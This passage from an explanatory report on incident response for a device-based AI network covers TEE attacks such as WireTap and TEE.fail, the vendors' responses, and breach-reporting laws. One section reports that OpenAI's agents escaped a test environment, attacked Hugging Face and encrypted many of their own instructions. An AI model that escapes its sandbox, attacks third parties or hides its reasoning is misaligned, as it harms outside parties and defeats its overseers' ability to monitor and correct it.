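If Rule A depended only on owners' promises, the company would have much less evidence, because someone can read a request without leaving a record. A decoy password could still reveal a leak, but it would not show whether the owner, another person in the house or malware on the computer had caused it. The company would have no series of signed attestations to compare and could not confirm afterward that the owner had stopped.

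Technical enforcement can produce evidence of bypass attempts that failed. The counter can record each permission request it refuses, and the verifier can record when a device presents an old software version. By contrast, a person who considers breaking a promise and decides against it leaves no record.

But privacy protections also limit the evidence. If the company keeps no prompts, it cannot tell which of the 1,800 requests contained a password, so it has to warn all 700 customers. If it deletes its job records after 30 days, it can identify the senders of only 600 requests. For the other 1,200, it would have to warn everyone who used the network in the two months before those 30 days.

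If the example network hid its customers' identities completely, it could not contact the affected ones. Customers' own software could solve this by keeping a private list of the device keys it has used. After an incident, the company would publish the bad key and the relevant dates. Each customer's program would then check its list and display a warning if it found a match, without the company learning who had seen one.

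Keeping job records for longer makes an investigation easier but creates a history of who used the network and when, which a thief or a government might want. A company can reduce the risk by recording the account, device, time and length of each request but not its text, and by deleting the records on a published schedule. It should base that schedule on how long a false attestation could go unnoticed, which in this example was up to 90 days.

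### How Secret Network and Phala responded in 2025

On 30 September 2025, researchers published WireTap, an attack that affected networks using Intel's SGX. Secret Network, whose test version the researchers had joined, said that in a recent upgrade it had already stopped admitting new machines, limited participation to a list of known operators and replaced the seed that its approved machines share. It had no evidence that anyone else had extracted the old seed.

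Closing admissions is a sensible first step. If a network replaces its shared secret while admissions are still open, an attacker with a forged attestation can join again and get the new secret.

A new seed does not protect data encrypted under the old one. Secret Network had already faced this problem in 2022 because of other flaws in Intel processors. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* explains that the network's seed could have revealed every private transaction since that version of the blockchain began. The flaws became public on 9 August, and the network froze registration on 5 October, 57 days later. Nobody can know for certain whether an attacker exploited the flaws before then.

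According to Secret Network, researchers reported the problem on 3 October. Within two days, its developers had confirmed with the researchers that the attack worked and had canceled the keys that machines used to register. By then, however, information about the flaws had been public for eight weeks.

Oasis, another blockchain network that uses TEEs, describes a design that would limit this kind of damage. It says it encrypts transactions with temporary keys that it regularly replaces and erases, so an attacker who breaks a machine cannot recover keys for older transactions. In the example network, erasing old keys would protect only requests that arrived before the owner broke the processor.

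Secret Network planned to readmit machines in two ways in its next release. Participants could approve a new machine by vote, or an operator could join without a vote by using Microsoft's Azure cloud, which can confirm that a machine is in a secure data center. Secret Network said it might add other cloud companies later.

Phala (2025), whose network also used SGX, announced on the day researchers published WireTap that it was shutting down its SGX machines and moving to Intel's TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. It described TDX as "hardened against physical bus-level attacks". Four weeks later, on 28 October, researchers published TEE.fail, which defeated TDX as well.

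Phala responded to TEE.fail by saying that its servers were in professionally managed data centers with biometric access and video surveillance. It conceded that attestation cannot show where a machine is or who has physical access to it. The move to TDX had replaced the broken component but left in place the assumption that no attacker could physically reach the memory.

All of these accounts come from networks with a reason to reassure their users. Secret Network's and Phala's responses also depend on servers in data centers, but Rezabek (2026) examined two recent methods of proving that a machine is in a known provider's facility and concluded that neither is enough alone.

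### Repair and readmission in homes

Nelson and colleagues say that teams should fix the root cause of an incident before putting a restored system back into use. If the cause is a programming error, the company can release an update and require a new attestation from each device, but no update will remove an owner's physical access to the processor's memory.

Nelson and colleagues list four ways to deal with such a risk, and the example network could use any of them:

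- Accept it by continuing as before and telling customers about the danger.
- Mitigate it by capping how many requests each device can receive.
- Transfer part of the cost by buying insurance that pays customers after a leak.
- Avoid it by sending sensitive requests only to rented servers in guarded buildings.

The company should probably choose the last option for the 4,000 computers with the same processor. They can return to ordinary jobs once investigators have checked their records, but another clean attestation is not enough to trust them with sensitive requests again. *SGX WireTap and Battering RAM*, a guide from Hacken, which sells security audits, also suggests steps beyond a fresh attestation, including closing admissions and replacing secrets within 48 hours, and requiring explicit approval before machines rejoin in the following weeks.

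If the owner of the three other suspended computers turns out to be innocent, the company should restore their access, pay what it owes and correct its records. If the evidence holds up, the owner should not be able to return with a new processor.

### What OpenAI's incidents show about evidence and reporting

Two OpenAI incidents from 2026 offer useful comparisons, although neither involved a network of users' devices.

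In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions over roughly four and a half days. Investigators recovered the actions from the agents' own logs in a coding environment and matched them with Hugging Face's platform logs. Many of the agents' instructions were encrypted, and investigators used an openly available AI model to help decipher them.

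That is far more than the example network could recover from an owner's home, but the total covers only the actions investigators could find. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, did not understand its role at first. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI asked for certain credentials to be canceled after an internal investigation, and discovered that it was responsible when it learned that they no longer worked.

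OpenAI presented its findings at a security conference on 5 August. On 26 August, 44 days after the last recorded action, it published the 37-page *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which also sets out its plans for containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. The research organizations METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

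That restriction mattered because OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing them in its own report, but the outside researchers' assignment did not cover the weeks when the company might have prevented the attack. After a bypass in the example network, the reviewers should be able to choose how far back to look.

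The other incident was access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to learn of the access, depending on the date in August, and another 10 to 40 days to report it.

A reporting deadline usually starts when a company becomes aware of an incident. A 24-hour limit would have removed most of the delay after the company became aware, but none of the longer delay before that. For a device network, better detection could therefore get warnings to customers sooner than a stricter deadline would.

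### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of connected hardware and software. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. These duties also cover products already on sale. Most of the Act's design rules do not apply until December 2027.

A manufacturer must report any actively exploited vulnerability in its product and any severe incident. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor is using it. Severe incidents include anything that harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect sensitive data.

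For either kind, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware. The final report on a vulnerability is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. For a severe incident, it is due within a month of the fuller notification. NCSC Ireland tells companies not to delay the early warning while they carry out a detailed technical analysis.

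Reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through an online platform. The platform is working, and ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* notes an upgrade on 4 November 2026. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. If the manufacturer takes too long, the authorities may inform users instead.

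The Act would probably cover the example network. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* summarizes final guidance from the European Commission, under which software that people install on their own devices is a regulated product, but software that they only reach remotely usually is not. The program on owners' computers is clearly a regulated product. The coordinator could count as part of the same product, because the program cannot get jobs without it. Giving the program away would not exempt the company, because the definition of a manufacturer in Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* includes those who supply products free of charge.

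Small companies have the same reporting duties, but the Act spares them fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

The false attestation in the timeline would probably count as a severe incident, because it let an owner read requests that the software was supposed to protect. Many other bypasses would not. For example, a customer who gets round Rule C with three accounts has not damaged the product's security, and an employee who adds a banned but harmless model to Rule B's list may not have either. The company could report such cases voluntarily, but the Act would not require it to tell anyone.

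### Other reporting laws

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Would it cover a small device network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of connected products on the EU market | An actively exploited vulnerability or a severe incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | Probably |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organizations in listed sectors | A significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report a month later | Usually not |
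| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health | Generally 15 days, with shorter limits for the gravest cases | Rarely |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay | No, if it only runs other companies' models |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | No |

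NIS2 is an EU directive, so each member state puts it into effect through its own laws. It generally excludes companies with fewer than 50 employees and annual turnover of no more than €10 million. The operator of a larger device network might qualify as a cloud computing provider, because the directive's definition includes shared computing resources in several locations. An incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to other people.

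The EU AI Act's reporting duty for high-risk systems has little practical effect yet, because the main rules for those systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Even then, a company that only supplies computing power would not normally be the provider of a customer's hiring or medical system. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have reporting duties, but a network does not become a provider just by running somebody else's finished model.

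SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its critical safety incidents include loss of control over a frontier model and theft of model weights, when either causes death or injury. A device owner reading strangers' requests would not count as such an incident, nor would a customer using too many devices. If a large AI developer ran the network, the law could apply to the developer's own models.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has no general exemption for small companies, so it may matter more to a small network than any of these except the Cyber Resilience Act. An organization responsible for personal data must usually report a breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the example network handles data on behalf of a business customer, it must tell that customer without undue delay, and the customer then decides whether to notify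 the authorities.

Under these laws, many bypasses of Rules B and C don't have to be reported. The company could close this gap by promising in its contracts to tell affected customers within 24 hours of discovering a bypass and to give the reviewers its incident records within a week. The contracts should also let the reviewers publish their findings if the company misses either deadline.
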